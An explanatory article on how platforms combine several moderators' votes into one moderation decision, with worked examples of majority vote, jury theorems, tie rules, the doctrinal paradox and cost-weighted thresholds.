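# Combining Several Reviewers' Votes into One Content Moderation Decision

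## From several judgements to one moderation decision

Content moderation means deciding which posts on an online platform break its rules, and whether to remove them, leave them up, or attach a label such as a warning. A reviewer is anyone who makes that judgement, usually a paid moderator or a crowd worker (someone who does small paid tasks online), sometimes a user serving as a juror, and increasingly an AI model. Platforms and researchers often have several reviewers, typically three to seven, judge the same post separately. A vote that the post breaks a rule is a flag. The reviewers whose votes on one post count together are a team, and the procedure that turns their votes into one decision is the aggregation rule. The most familiar aggregation rule is majority vote, under which the decision is the answer that more than half the team gave.

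Reviewers make mistakes, which is the main reason for asking more than one. In *Improving the accuracy of Community Standards enforcement by certainty estimation*, Nguyen, Shi and colleagues (2020) attribute these mistakes to bias, which is a trait of the individual reviewer, and noise, which comes from vague guidelines, subjective judgement, or slips under fatigue and pressure. A second and third opinion should help most with the slips, since the next reviewer is unlikely to be tired at the same moment. Additional opinions help less when the rules are vague. According to Meta's *Helping reviewers make the right calls*, two reviewers of the same post would in theory always agree, but judgements vary where a policy is not prescriptive enough. Volunteer moderators on Reddit also disagree often enough that *The Gray Area* (2026) is devoted to the comments they disputed.

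Each extra reviewer adds labour. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), which simulates moderators' workload, assumes that one moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour and that three moderators see each tweet, so an hour of one moderator's work covers about 33 different tweets. The study treats three reviewers as a conservative assumption, because large platforms leave many decisions to a single reviewer or an algorithm. Teams seem better suited to cases where a mistake would be unusually serious or where the platform needs a label it can trust. In *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?*, Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou (2026) studied one such case, triple human verification in the takedown of child sexual abuse material.

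### From a report to a decision

A post reaches reviewers because a user reported it or because software flagged it. King and Gotimer's *How We Review Content* describes Facebook's process in 2020. Software removed some posts automatically when it rated a violation as nearly certain. It ranked the rest by how fast they were spreading, how severe the harm might be and how likely a violation was, and human reviewers worked through the ranking.

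The Oversight Board's *United States posts discussing abortion* (2023) describes the moderation of three posts. The Board is an outside body whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Each post mocked the author's political opponents by attributing to them some version of "we will kill you". A classifier, a program that sorts posts into categories, sent all three to human review. Each post's first reviewer judged it to be a death threat, Meta removed it, and the user appealed. On two of the posts, a second reviewer agreed with the removal. On the other, the second reviewer found no violation. Meta generally requires two reviews to overturn an initial decision, so that post went to a third reviewer, who judged it a threat, and it stayed down. When the Board took up the cases, Meta conceded that none of the posts broke its rules. Six of the seven reviewers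 had been wrong, although the Board did not consider the posts ambiguous.

Meta's appeal procedure was in effect a rule for combining votes. Two of the posts received two flags and no votes to keep them, and the third received two flags and one vote to keep it. Requiring every reviewer to agree before removal would have kept the third post up. No way of counting the votes would have kept the other two up, because every reviewer who saw them flagged them. Why so many reviewers erred remains unclear. All seven worked in Asia, and the Board thought they might have missed the American political context. Meta attributed the mistakes to human error, and it does not require reviewers to record their reasons.

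### Three uses of the same votes

Enforcement of this kind, where the platform acts on the post itself, is only one of three uses that Nguyen and colleagues list for reviewers' decisions. A mistake does different damage in each. In enforcement, a wrong decision takes down a harmless post or leaves a harmful one up, which harms a particular person.

Engineers also use the decisions as training data, from which a classifier learns to tell violating posts from innocent ones. One wrong label among many thousands probably has little effect, but if reviewers make the same mistake repeatedly, the classifier will reproduce it on posts no reviewer sees. The Oversight Board warned that wrongful removals can become cyclical in this way.

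Platforms also have reviewers judge samples of content to estimate prevalence, or how common violations are. Companies usually report prevalence as a share of views, so a violating post with a million views counts for more than one that nobody saw. For combining votes, the share of violating posts among those that reach reviewers is more useful, and from here on "prevalence" usually means that share.

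When reviewers label posts only to measure how common violations are, their mistakes still affect the result. Meta may therefore have two people label a sampled item, with a third if they disagree. Changes in how reviewers work can still shift the measurement. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in a single quarter. Meta attributed the apparent rise to better reviewer training and revised workflows, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples, so the content itself may not have changed.

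AI models now do much of this measuring. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the image-sharing platform Pinterest in which a large language model labels the daily sample. These labels never trigger action against a post or a user. Human reviewers used to produce the labels but now check the model. Before Pinterest adopts the model for a policy, it compares the model's measurements with the majority vote of three reviewers.

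### Two kinds of error

*Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, published by the field's professional association, TSPA, defines a false positive as an action taken when none was due and a false negative as a failure to act when action was due. In removal decisions, these are wrongful removals and missed violations.

Recall is the share of violating posts that the platform acts on, so every missed violation lowers it. Precision is the share of the posts it acts on that are violations, so every wrongful removal lowers it. A platform can raise either measure by letting the other fall. For example, removing everything gives perfect recall, and removing only the most blatant post of the day gives close to perfect precision.

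Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of the posts in a review queue violate the rule, and that each reviewer flags 70% of the violating posts and 10% of the innocent ones. If one reviewer judges 1,000 posts alone, the expected result is that they flag 35 of the 50 violating posts and 95 of the 950 innocent ones.

| | Violating posts | Innocent posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35 | 95 | 130 |
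| Not flagged | 15 | 855 | 870 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is 35 out of 50, or 0.70. Precision is 35 out of 130, or about 0.27. If the platform removed whatever this reviewer flagged, nearly three removals in four would be wrongful. The reviewer is not especially careless, since nine innocent posts in ten pass without trouble. But innocent posts outnumber violating ones by nineteen to one, and a tenth of a very large group is more than two thirds of a small one. In general, with prevalence *p*, a flag rate *r* on violating posts and a flag rate *f* on innocent posts,

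precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Plain accuracy, the share of all posts judged correctly, hides the problem. The reviewer is right on 890 of the 1,000 posts, but a platform that removed nothing would be right on 950.

Precision also depends heavily on what is in the queue. If half the posts in the queue violate the rule, the same reviewer's precision rises to 0.875. Ranking posts before people see them can therefore raise precision considerably. Meta's *Precision* defines the measure in much the same way and estimates it from samples, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts enforcement precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Those figures cover automated removals as well as human ones, so they do not measure the precision of human reviewers alone. To reach 91%, the reviewer in the example would need a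 queue in which about 59% of posts were violations. At a prevalence of 5%, the same reviewer would have to cut false flags from 10% of innocent posts to under 0.4%. Much of the argument over aggregation rules is about whether combining votes can close that sort of gap, and how much recall would be lost.

The same errors can be partly corrected when the goal is to measure how common violations are. The lone reviewer flags 13% of posts when the true figure is 5%. If the platform knows how often the reviewer flags violating posts (70%) and innocent ones (10%), it can subtract the second rate from the 13% and divide by the difference between the two rates: (0.13 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.05. Dobi and colleagues reserve this correction, known as Rogan–Gladen, for cases where false positives become large relative to the measured level. This can often happen when violations are rare. With true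 prevalence at 0.1%, a labeller that wrongly flags only one innocent item in a thousand produces about as many false flags as true ones. The correction recovers only the total. It cannot identify which 35 of the 130 flagged posts are real violations, so it does not help the person whose post was removed.

### Where the right answers come from

All these figures depend on knowing which posts really were violations. In practice, researchers and platforms compare reviewers' decisions with reference labels, which are the answers they have agreed to treat as correct. Academic studies often rely on expert coders who apply a written codebook. When coders disagree, a senior colleague or a discussion may settle the answer in a step called adjudication. Platforms tend to use their own policy specialists.

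Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) describe a current example of the specialist route in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*. Pinterest ranks sources of labels by trustworthiness. Policy experts, who write the rules and decide what they mean, rank highest, followed by subject-matter experts, then experienced leads, and finally the large teams of ordinary reviewers and the AI models, which are cheap and less reliable. The subject-matter experts label and adjudicate a "Golden Set" of posts, and Pinterest scores the other sources of labels against it. Candidates for the set come from user reports and prevalence samples. A model estimates how closely each candidate resembles posts already in the set, and the system favours the least similar ones so that scarce expert time goes to new kinds of material. Each release of the set is a fixed version, and publishing it triggers a new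 round of scoring.

The scoring keeps two properties apart. Correctness is agreement with the Golden Set. Reliability is agreement among the reviewers themselves, which Pinterest measures with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ the rate to expect by chance. The correction for chance matters when violations are rare. Two reviewers like the one in the example, making unrelated mistakes, would agree on about 81% of posts, yet their kappa would be only about 0.15, because both leave most posts alone anyway. Low reliability points to an ambiguous policy or poor training. High reliability with low correctness is worse news for anyone who hopes to fix errors by voting, since it means the reviewers share the same misunderstanding.

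On a Golden Set of adult content, the majority vote of three non-expert reviewers beat one such reviewer by 2.5 percentage points in precision and 4.0 in recall, and it wrongly flagged 2.8 points fewer of the innocent posts. These are modest improvements in both missed violations and false flags. Pinterest does not publish the scores behind these differences. The set is also balanced between violating and innocent posts, which real queues seldom are, so its precision figures would not carry over to a queue where violations are rare. The reduction in false flags carries over better.

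Reference labels contain errors, and these count against the reviewer being tested. Suppose that, among the same 1,000 posts, the experts correctly label all 50 violations but also mislabel 2% of the innocent posts, or 19 posts, as violations. A reviewer who is never wrong would then catch only 50 of the 69 labelled violations, a measured recall of 72%. Reference labels also go out of date. When Pinterest changes a policy, its experts relabel the existing Golden Set under the new wording, and some posts get a different label although they have not changed.

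Labels from a platform's own specialists are also limited because "correct" then means correct by the platform's own standard, as Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) state in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta. If the first decision, the second review and the audit all rest on the same misreading of a policy, audited precision comes out too high, and successful appeals, which might have exposed the problem, become rarer. Users' appeals offer a partial check. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users in the EU appealed. That is not an error rate for moderation as a whole, because users choose what to appeal. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the number of reversals is better read as a minimum number of errors. If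 a platform removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of them on the original evidence, it has conceded that about 4.7% of its removals were wrong, whatever its audit found. This minimum holds only to the extent that the platform reversed those decisions because they were wrong, not out of goodwill.

The same paper points out that the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy of automated moderation without defining accuracy. A platform may measure it by re-reviewing a sample of decisions, or by counting every decision that no complaint overturned as accurate. With the second method, granting fewer complaints improves the score.

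### Five views, three disputes

There are five main views on how a team's votes should become a decision. The simplest is to count every vote equally and let the majority decide. The second is to set the number of flags needed for removal by how much harm each kind of error would do. A single flag might be enough where a missed threat could get someone hurt, while political speech might require four flags out of five. The third is to give more weight to reviewers with better records, as CLARA, the system that Nguyen and colleagues built at Facebook, does by estimating how often each reviewer errs. The fourth is to start with few votes and ask for another only when those leave real doubt. People who hold the fifth view doubt that contested posts have one right answer, and think that choosing whose judgements count matters more than how the votes are counted. Much of the disagreement is about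 whether reviewers err independently or one reviewer's error on a post makes the next reviewer's error likelier, as the abortion cases suggest it can; whether a small team beats a single reviewer on real posts by enough to justify the extra work; and whether team members should vote alone or discuss the case first.

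## The case for simple majority vote

Majority vote requires only the votes. A platform that wants to weight reviewers' votes by their past accuracy must first build up a record for each reviewer, and it has none for a new hire or for a crowd worker who labels twenty posts and leaves. Under majority vote, a new team can start on its first post. Anyone who can see the votes can check the result by counting them, so a user who appeals, or an auditor, can confirm that two of three reviewers flagged the post without using a statistical model. Every reviewer's vote counts equally, so the platform never has to explain why one reviewer's reading of a post overrode two others'.

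*Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), which describes how to label text with eleven AI models, lists several reasons for choosing majority vote: it is easy to interpret, has no settings to tune and needs no training data. It also reports that in earlier studies with 10 to 20 fairly skilled annotators, majority vote beat more complex statistical models, which can fit noise instead of real patterns. Those groups were larger than most moderation teams. In a simulation with three votes per item in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), counting votes equally and weighting them by reliability both gave 81% correct labels, while the Dawid–Skene model, which infers each reviewer's typical mistakes from the votes alone, reached 88%.

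Simple majority also does well in more general comparisons. Hastie and Kameda, in *The Robust Beauty of Majority Rules in Group Decisions*, compared nine group decision rules in a simulated environment. Majority rule performed about as well as much more laborious methods, such as averaging everyone's numerical judgements, and a study with human participants supported the main findings. In *Group Performance Depends on the Majority Rule*, each member of a group looked at a noisy display and voted on whether it contained a signal. Groups of five and seven were most accurate under simple majority, and their accuracy fell as the required majority rose. However, each display had a definite right answer, and moderation policies are rarely that clear.

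### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical argument for majority vote dates from 1785, when the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published what is now known as his jury theorem. The theorem assumes that one of two possible answers is correct and that every voter has the same probability *p*, above one half, of choosing it. It also assumes that voters err independently, so one voter's mistake gives no clue about whether the next will make one. Under these assumptions, a majority of an odd-numbered group of three or more is more likely to be right than any single member, and the probability of a correct majority rises towards 1 as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, where more tosses make a correct majority more likely.

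For three reviewers the calculation is short. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability *p*³, or if exactly two are. Any one of the three could be the reviewer who errs, and each of these cases has probability *p*²(1 − *p*). The total is

*P*₃ = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

Subtracting *p* gives the advantage of a team of three equally skilled, independent reviewers over one of them, *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1). This is positive when *p* is between one half and 1, and it peaks at about 9.6 percentage points when *p* is about 0.79. The same reasoning gives the figures for larger teams.

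| Accuracy of each reviewer | 1 reviewer | 3 reviewers | 5 reviewers | 7 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.290 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.710 |
| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.874 |
| 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.896 | 0.942 | 0.967 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.972 | 0.991 | 0.997 |

Each added pair of reviewers helps less than the pair before. If each reviewer is right 70% of the time, going from one reviewer to three raises the majority's accuracy by 8.4 percentage points, going from three to five adds 5.3, and going from five to seven adds 3.7. Two new votes can change the outcome only when the margin was one vote and both go to the losing side. The margin is always one vote with a single reviewer, but three reviewers split two to one on 63% of posts and five split three to two on 44%, so extra votes can correct fewer decisions as the panel grows. At 100 posts an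 hour per reviewer, each added pair takes 20 hours of work per thousand posts. The first pair prevents a net 84 wrong decisions in those thousand posts, and the third prevents 37.

Better reviewers often help more than additional ones. Three reviewers who are each right 80% of the time outperform seven who are each right 70% of the time, and seven reviewers at 60% are barely better than one at 70%. A platform with a fixed budget might therefore gain more from training or clearer guidelines than from a fourth and fifth reviewer.

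In the top row of the table, by contrast, reviewers are wrong more often than right, and each added pair makes the majority worse. Even a reviewer who is very accurate overall can be worse than a coin toss on violating posts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry makes the equivalent point about judges, who must be more likely right than wrong both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. Suppose a hateful phrase is so well coded that each reviewer flags only 40% of the posts that use it, along with 2% of innocent posts. If 5% of posts are violations, one reviewer is right 95.1% of the time. A majority of three is right 96.6% of the time, but it catches only 35% of violations, down from 40% for one reviewer. A platform that monitored only overall accuracy would record an improvement while missing more violations.

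When reviewers are right more than half the time on both violating and innocent posts, majority vote reduces both kinds of error. The reviewer in the earlier example flags 70% of violating posts and 10% of innocent ones, in a queue where 5% of posts are violations. Teams of such reviewers, if their errors were independent, would perform as follows.

| Team size | Recall | Innocent posts removed | Precision |
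|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 10% | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 2.8% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.9% | 0.84 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 0.3% | 0.94 |

Precision improves far more than recall because most posts in the queue are innocent and each reviewer wrongly flags relatively few of them, so two reviewers seldom wrongly flag the same one. These figures are probably too optimistic for real teams, whose errors are not independent. Even when reviewers vote secretly and separately, they read the same vague guideline and may lack the same context, as Meta's reviewers apparently did in the abortion cases.

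Better agreement also does not prove that a majority is more accurate. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared AI models' labels with those of three human coders. The models agreed more with the coders' majority label than with individual coders. The average difference was 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, measures agreement corrected for chance. The paper cautions that the majority may have overruled a defensible minority reading. The jury theorem also requires that a correct answer exist before anyone votes. A written policy can supply one, at least for the posts it clearly covers.

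Majority voting also has a problem when reviewers differ in skill. Suppose one reviewer is right 90% of the time and two others 60%. Their majority is right 79% of the time, so the platform would do better to let the best reviewer decide alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such differences the main threat to the claim that larger groups decide better. But a platform that doesn't know which reviewer is best would have to pick one at random, and would then be right only 70% of the time. Equal votes are therefore sensible for a platform that knows little about its reviewers. The case for them weakens as the platform learns which reviewers are more accurate, provided it measures accuracy well.

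### Ties

An odd number of reviewers cannot tie on a yes-or-no question, which is a good reason to use three, five or seven. Some teams are still even-sized because a reviewer skips a post or the platform starts with two reviewers to save labour. Platforms then need a rule for ties, and the choice of rule can matter more than the second reviewer's vote. The table shows two reviewers like the one in the example, who again make independent errors.

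| If the two reviewers disagree | Recall | Innocent posts removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the post up | 0.49 | 1% | 0.72 |
| Remove the post | 0.91 | 19% | 0.20 |
| Toss a coin | 0.70 | 10% | 0.27 |
| Ask a third reviewer | 0.78 | 2.8% | 0.60 |

With two reviewers, leaving tied posts up prevents most wrongful removals but misses half the violations. Removing them has the opposite effect, because a single flag is enough. Breaking ties with a coin toss gives exactly the error rates of one reviewer working alone, so the platform pays for a second reviewer without gaining accuracy. The same is true of larger even-numbered teams. For example, four reviewers with a coin toss for ties are exactly as accurate as three.

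A third vote gives the same result as having three reviewers from the start, and only about a fifth of the posts in the example would need one. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), which describes a way of grouping annotators who tend to agree, likewise brings in a third or fifth annotator when a vote ties. Some platforms might prefer to give a senior reviewer the casting vote. In a team of two, this makes the junior reviewer's vote irrelevant, because the decision always matches the senior reviewer's vote.

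A tie-breaking rule that looks arbitrary can still favour one label. The AI-CROWD procedure breaks ties by the alphabetical order of the labels. With the labels "hateful" and "not hateful", every tied post would be labelled hateful.

### May's theorem and the two answers

Majority vote also has a defence that does not depend on anyone being right. It comes from the mathematician Kenneth May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out his four conditions, which for a moderation team amount to this:

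- **Universal domain:** the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- **Anonymity:** if two reviewers swapped votes, the decision would stay the same.
- **Neutrality:** if every reviewer reversed their vote, the decision would reverse too.
- **Positive responsiveness:** a reviewer who switches to one answer never makes that answer less likely to win, and if the vote was tied, the switch settles it.

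May proved that majority vote is the only rule for a two-way choice that meets four conditions: it always gives a result (possibly a tie), it treats all voters alike (anonymity), it treats both options alike (neutrality), and one vote shifting toward an option that is tied or ahead makes that option win (positive responsiveness). Any other rule therefore violates at least one of them. Weighting reviewers by their record violates anonymity, and requiring four flags out of five before removal violates neutrality.

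Anonymity ensures that no reviewer's vote counts more than another's, but it does less to protect the person who wrote the post. The theorem concerns a fixed group of voters, but a platform assigns posts to whoever is available. If two separate teams of three reviewers from the example judged the same violating post, they would reach opposite decisions about a third of the time. A user might reasonably find that less fair than a weighted vote that gave more consistent results.

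Neutrality is harder to defend for removals. It suits an election between two candidates, where neither starts with a better claim to win. But removing a post takes something away from a particular person, and many people would want the platform to have a good reason for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that a rule may justifiably break neutrality where there is a presumption in favour of one answer, such as innocence in a jury trial. Goodin and List, in *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule*, also restrict their defence of May's conditions to choices where neither the voters nor the options are legitimately unequal, and they give some expert panels and some jury decisions as exceptions. The presumption could also favour removal. For a credible threat of violence, a platform might want to remove the post unless most reviewers were sure it was harmless.

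Majority vote also faces a statistical objection. It is the most accurate rule when voters are equally competent and independent and both answers are equally likely before anyone votes, but the last condition is far from met in a queue where 5% of posts are violations. Out of 1,000 posts in the example, a majority of three would remove about 66. About 18 of those would have three flags, and 17 of the 18 would be real violations. The other 48 would have two flags, and only 22 of them would be violations. Majority vote removes both groups, although a post with two flags is slightly more likely to be acceptable than to be a violation.

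Majority vote treats a wrongful removal and a missed violation as equally bad. A defender could argue that any other threshold requires someone to decide how much worse a wrongful removal is, and that platforms have reasons to distrust whoever decides, but treating the two errors as equal is also a decision about how they compare. Equal treatment seems most reasonable for votes that produce training data or measure prevalence, where no one's post is at stake.

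### Rules with several conditions

Many moderation rules have more than one condition. Suppose a platform defines hate speech as a post that (a) targets people for a protected characteristic such as ethnicity or nationality and (b) dehumanises them. Three reviewers judge a post that reads "These newcomers are rats". The first thinks "newcomers" means immigrants and "rats" is dehumanising. The second agrees that the post is about immigrants but takes "rats" as an ordinary insult meaning cheats. The third finds "rats" dehumanising but thinks the post is about wealthy people driving up the rent.

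| | Targets a protected group? | Dehumanises? | Hate speech? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | **No** |

If the platform takes a majority vote on each condition, both conditions hold and the post comes down, even though two of the three reviewers think it does not break the rule. If the platform takes a majority vote on the final verdict, the post stays up. Legal scholars call this conflict the doctrinal paradox, because it arises when a court of several judges applies a legal doctrine with more than one part. It can occur even when every reviewer's judgments are consistent, because it comes from how the platform combines the votes.

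The paradox requires a particular pattern of disagreement, which may or may not be common. List (2001), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, calculated how often it would occur under different assumptions. With three independent judges, it occurs about 9% of the time if all four combinations of answers to two questions are equally likely, and about 22% of the time if each judge is almost equally likely to answer "both conditions hold", "only the first" or "only the second". These likelihoods are assumed, and *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) notes that it is unclear how much the paradox matters in practice. It should be most frequent on borderline posts, which a platform is most likely to send to several people.

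The choice of procedure affects the error rates even when the paradox is rare. Suppose each of three reviewers judges each condition correctly 80% of the time, and all judgements are independent. The table gives the chance that the platform removes a post.

| The post really meets | One reviewer | Majority on the verdict | Majority on each condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions | 64% | 70% | 80% |
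| One condition | 16% | 7% | 9% |
| Neither | 4% | 0.5% | 1% |

Voting on each condition catches more violations but also removes slightly more innocent posts. Alabert and Farré (2018) prove in *The doctrinal paradox* that, in a model like this one, voting on each condition is better whenever the two error rates count equally, whatever the group's size or skill. When one error matters more, either procedure can be better.

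Voting on the verdict works less well when a rule has several conditions. If a rule has two, a reviewer must judge both correctly to recognise a violation, so one who is right 70% of the time on each condition flags only 49% of real violations. Because that is below one half, the jury theorem implies that adding reviewers lowers the share caught. A majority of three voting on the verdict catches 48.5%, while a majority vote on each condition separately catches 61%. For a majority vote on the verdict to catch more violations than a single reviewer, reviewers must be right more than about 71% of the time on each condition (the square root of one half). With three conditions, the threshold is about 79%.

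Voting on each condition also gives the platform a reason to offer the user. List shows that this procedure is always at least as good as voting directly on the verdict at reaching the right verdict for the right reasons. Its drawback in the example is that the platform would have to defend a removal that most of its own reviewers opposed. List and Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that no systematic method can solve every problem of this kind. A platform can at least choose its procedure before it sees the votes, because the procedure determines the verdict on a post like this one.

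### More than two labels

Reviewers often choose among several answers, such as leave up, add a warning or remove, and none may get more than half the votes. Most studies therefore use plurality, under which the answer with the most votes wins. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) groups the items in four datasets related to content moderation by the winning answer's share of the votes. One group is for winners with half the votes or fewer, and the mix of groups differs considerably between datasets.

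Goodin and List extend May's theorem to choices among more than two options. If each voter names only one option, plurality is the only rule that meets suitably generalised versions of the four conditions. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, also extend the jury theorem. They prove that the correct option is the most likely winner as long as each voter is more likely to choose it than any other single option, even if each voter is right less than half the time. For example, if three reviewers each pick the right one of three labels 40% of the time, and each wrong label 30% of the time, their plurality vote is right 42% of the time with ties broken at random. With only two labels, a majority vote of three reviewers who are each right 40% of the time would be right 35% of the time.

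Majority voting doesn't help if the reviewers are only guessing. Vilone (2022), in *Noise and Fluctuations Can Undermine the Efficiency of Majority Rule*, simulated groups of five choosing among five labels. Counting votes beat following a randomly chosen member when members were right 50% or 95% of the time, but did no better when they were right 20% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among five labels.

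With three or more labels, even an odd-sized team can tie. If three reviewers vote independently, are each right 60% of the time and divide their errors evenly between two wrong labels, all three will choose different labels on about 14% of posts. Plurality voting can also split the votes of reviewers who agree that a post breaks a rule. If two of five reviewers find no violation and the other three choose hate speech, harassment and a threat, "no violation" wins with two votes.

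Platforms can avoid this by asking first whether the post breaks any rule and only then which one. They can also ask a separate yes-or-no question about each label. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, did this for nearly 100,000 posts about the 2024 US election, asking AI models whether each post contained conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation or satire. A majority vote among the three best models settled each question, so a post could receive several labels or none. Separate questions work well when the labels are independent. If one label follows logically from others, as hate speech followed from its two conditions, separate majorities can again contradict each other.

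## The case for setting the threshold by the cost of each error

Under majority vote, a team of three needs two flags to remove a post, whether it is a death threat or a joke about a politician. Critics of the rule think a threshold of half the votes is arbitrary, because wrongly keeping a post and wrongly removing one are seldom equally harmful. If a platform leaves up a credible threat, someone may get hurt, while a user who loses a harmless post can appeal and get it back. In the week of an election, wrongly removing a political opinion may be the worse mistake, since a successful appeal can come too late to matter. These critics still count every reviewer's vote equally, but they give up neutrality between keeping and removing a post, which May's theorem requires.

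### Where the threshold can go

A k-of-n rule acts on a post when at least *k* of its *n* reviewers flag it. The one-yes rule sets *k* = 1, so a single flag is enough. Majority vote in an odd-sized team sets *k* = (*n* + 1)/2, which means two flags of three or three of five. Unanimity sets *k* = *n*. A supermajority lies between majority and unanimity, such as four flags of five, so a team of three cannot have one.

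Suppose that reviewers err independently, and that each flags a violating post with probability *r* and an innocent one with probability *f*. The chance that exactly *j* of *n* reviewers flag a violating post is C(*n*, *j*) *r*ʲ(1 − *r*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* reviewers from *n*. Adding up these chances for every count that reaches the threshold gives the rule's recall, and the same sum with *f* gives its false-flag rate, the share of innocent posts it acts on:

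recall = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *r*ʲ(1 − *r*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for *j* from *k* to *n*

false-flag rate = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *f*ʲ(1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for *j* from *k* to *n*

A team under the one-yes rule misses a violation only if every reviewer misses it, so its recall is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Under unanimity, recall is *r*ⁿ. The table applies these formulas to three reviewers from the running example, who each flag 70% of violating posts and 10% of innocent ones, in a queue of 1,000 posts of which 50 are violations.

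| Rule | Recall | False-flag rate | Precision | Violations missed | Innocent posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-yes | 0.973 | 27.1% | 0.16 | 1 | 257 |
| Majority | 0.784 | 2.8% | 0.60 | 11 | 27 |
| Unanimity | 0.343 | 0.1% | 0.95 | 33 | 1 |

The one-yes rule catches nearly every violation but takes down more than a quarter of innocent posts. Unanimity almost never removes an innocent post, but it misses two-thirds of violations, more than a single reviewer would miss.

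Lowering the threshold on the same votes can never reduce recall or the number of wrongful removals. A platform that lowers its threshold from *k* + 1 to *k* still removes every post with at least *k* + 1 flags, and it also removes the posts with exactly *k* flags. This holds regardless of the reviewers' skill or independence. If a study finds that majority vote caught more violations than the one-yes rule, the researchers must have applied the two rules to different votes or different posts.

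Reviewers may, however, vote differently if they know the threshold. Under a one-yes rule, a reviewer's flag decides the outcome only when nobody else flags the post, which is itself evidence that the post is harmless. A reviewer who reasons this way may not flag a doubtful post. *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2002) shows that when people want the same outcome but differ in ability, voting one's honest opinion is rational under a threshold rule only if the threshold is the best one available. A badly chosen threshold can therefore lead reviewers to vote against their honest opinions, as well as combine their votes poorly.

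### Turning costs into a number of flags

Let *W* be the cost of a wrongful removal, *M* the cost of a missed violation, and *q* the probability that a post is a violation given the votes on it. Removing the post has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*W*, and leaving it up has an expected cost of *qM*. Removal is the cheaper choice when *q*/(1 − *q*), the odds that the post is a violation, exceeds *W*/*M*. By Bayes' theorem, those odds equal the odds before anyone voted multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable these votes are for a violating post than for an innocent one. So the platform should remove the post when

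[*p* / (1 − *p*)] × likelihood ratio > *W* / *M*,

where *p* is the prevalence in the queue.

If reviewers vote independently, each flag multiplies the likelihood ratio by *r*/*f*, which is 7 in the example, and each vote to keep multiplies it by (1 − *r*)/(1 − *f*), which is one third. At 5% prevalence, the odds of a violation before any votes are 1 to 19.

| Flags out of three | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a violation, 5% prevalence | Chance of a violation, 50% prevalence |
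|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.2% | 4% |
| 1 | 0.78 | 4% | 44% |
| 2 | 16.3 | 46% | 94% |
| 3 | 343 | 95% | 99.7% |

A post flagged by two of the three reviewers has only a 46% chance of being a violation, so if missed violations and wrongful removals are equally harmful, the platform should remove only the posts that all three flag. This rule makes slightly fewer mistakes than majority vote, 34 per thousand posts compared with 37. The mistakes affect different people, though, because nearly all of the 34 are missed violations and most of the 37 are wrongful removals.

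Other error costs change the best threshold more sharply. The next table gives the expected cost per thousand posts, with the less costly error counted as one unit and the lowest cost in each row in bold.

| Assumption | One-yes | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removal costs 10 times as much | 2,576 | 277 | **42** |
| Equal costs | 259 | 37 | **34** |
| Missed violation costs 5 times as much | 264 | **81** | 165 |
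| Missed violation costs 50 times as much | **325** | 567 | 1,643 |

The top row literally applies the old legal maxim that ten guilty people should escape rather than one innocent suffer. For this team and queue, majority vote is the best of the three rules when a miss is between about 1.2 and 24 times as bad as a wrongful removal. If a miss is worse than that, a single flag should be enough. If a wrongful removal is more than 18 times as bad as a miss, even three flags are too few, and the platform should remove nothing based on these votes.

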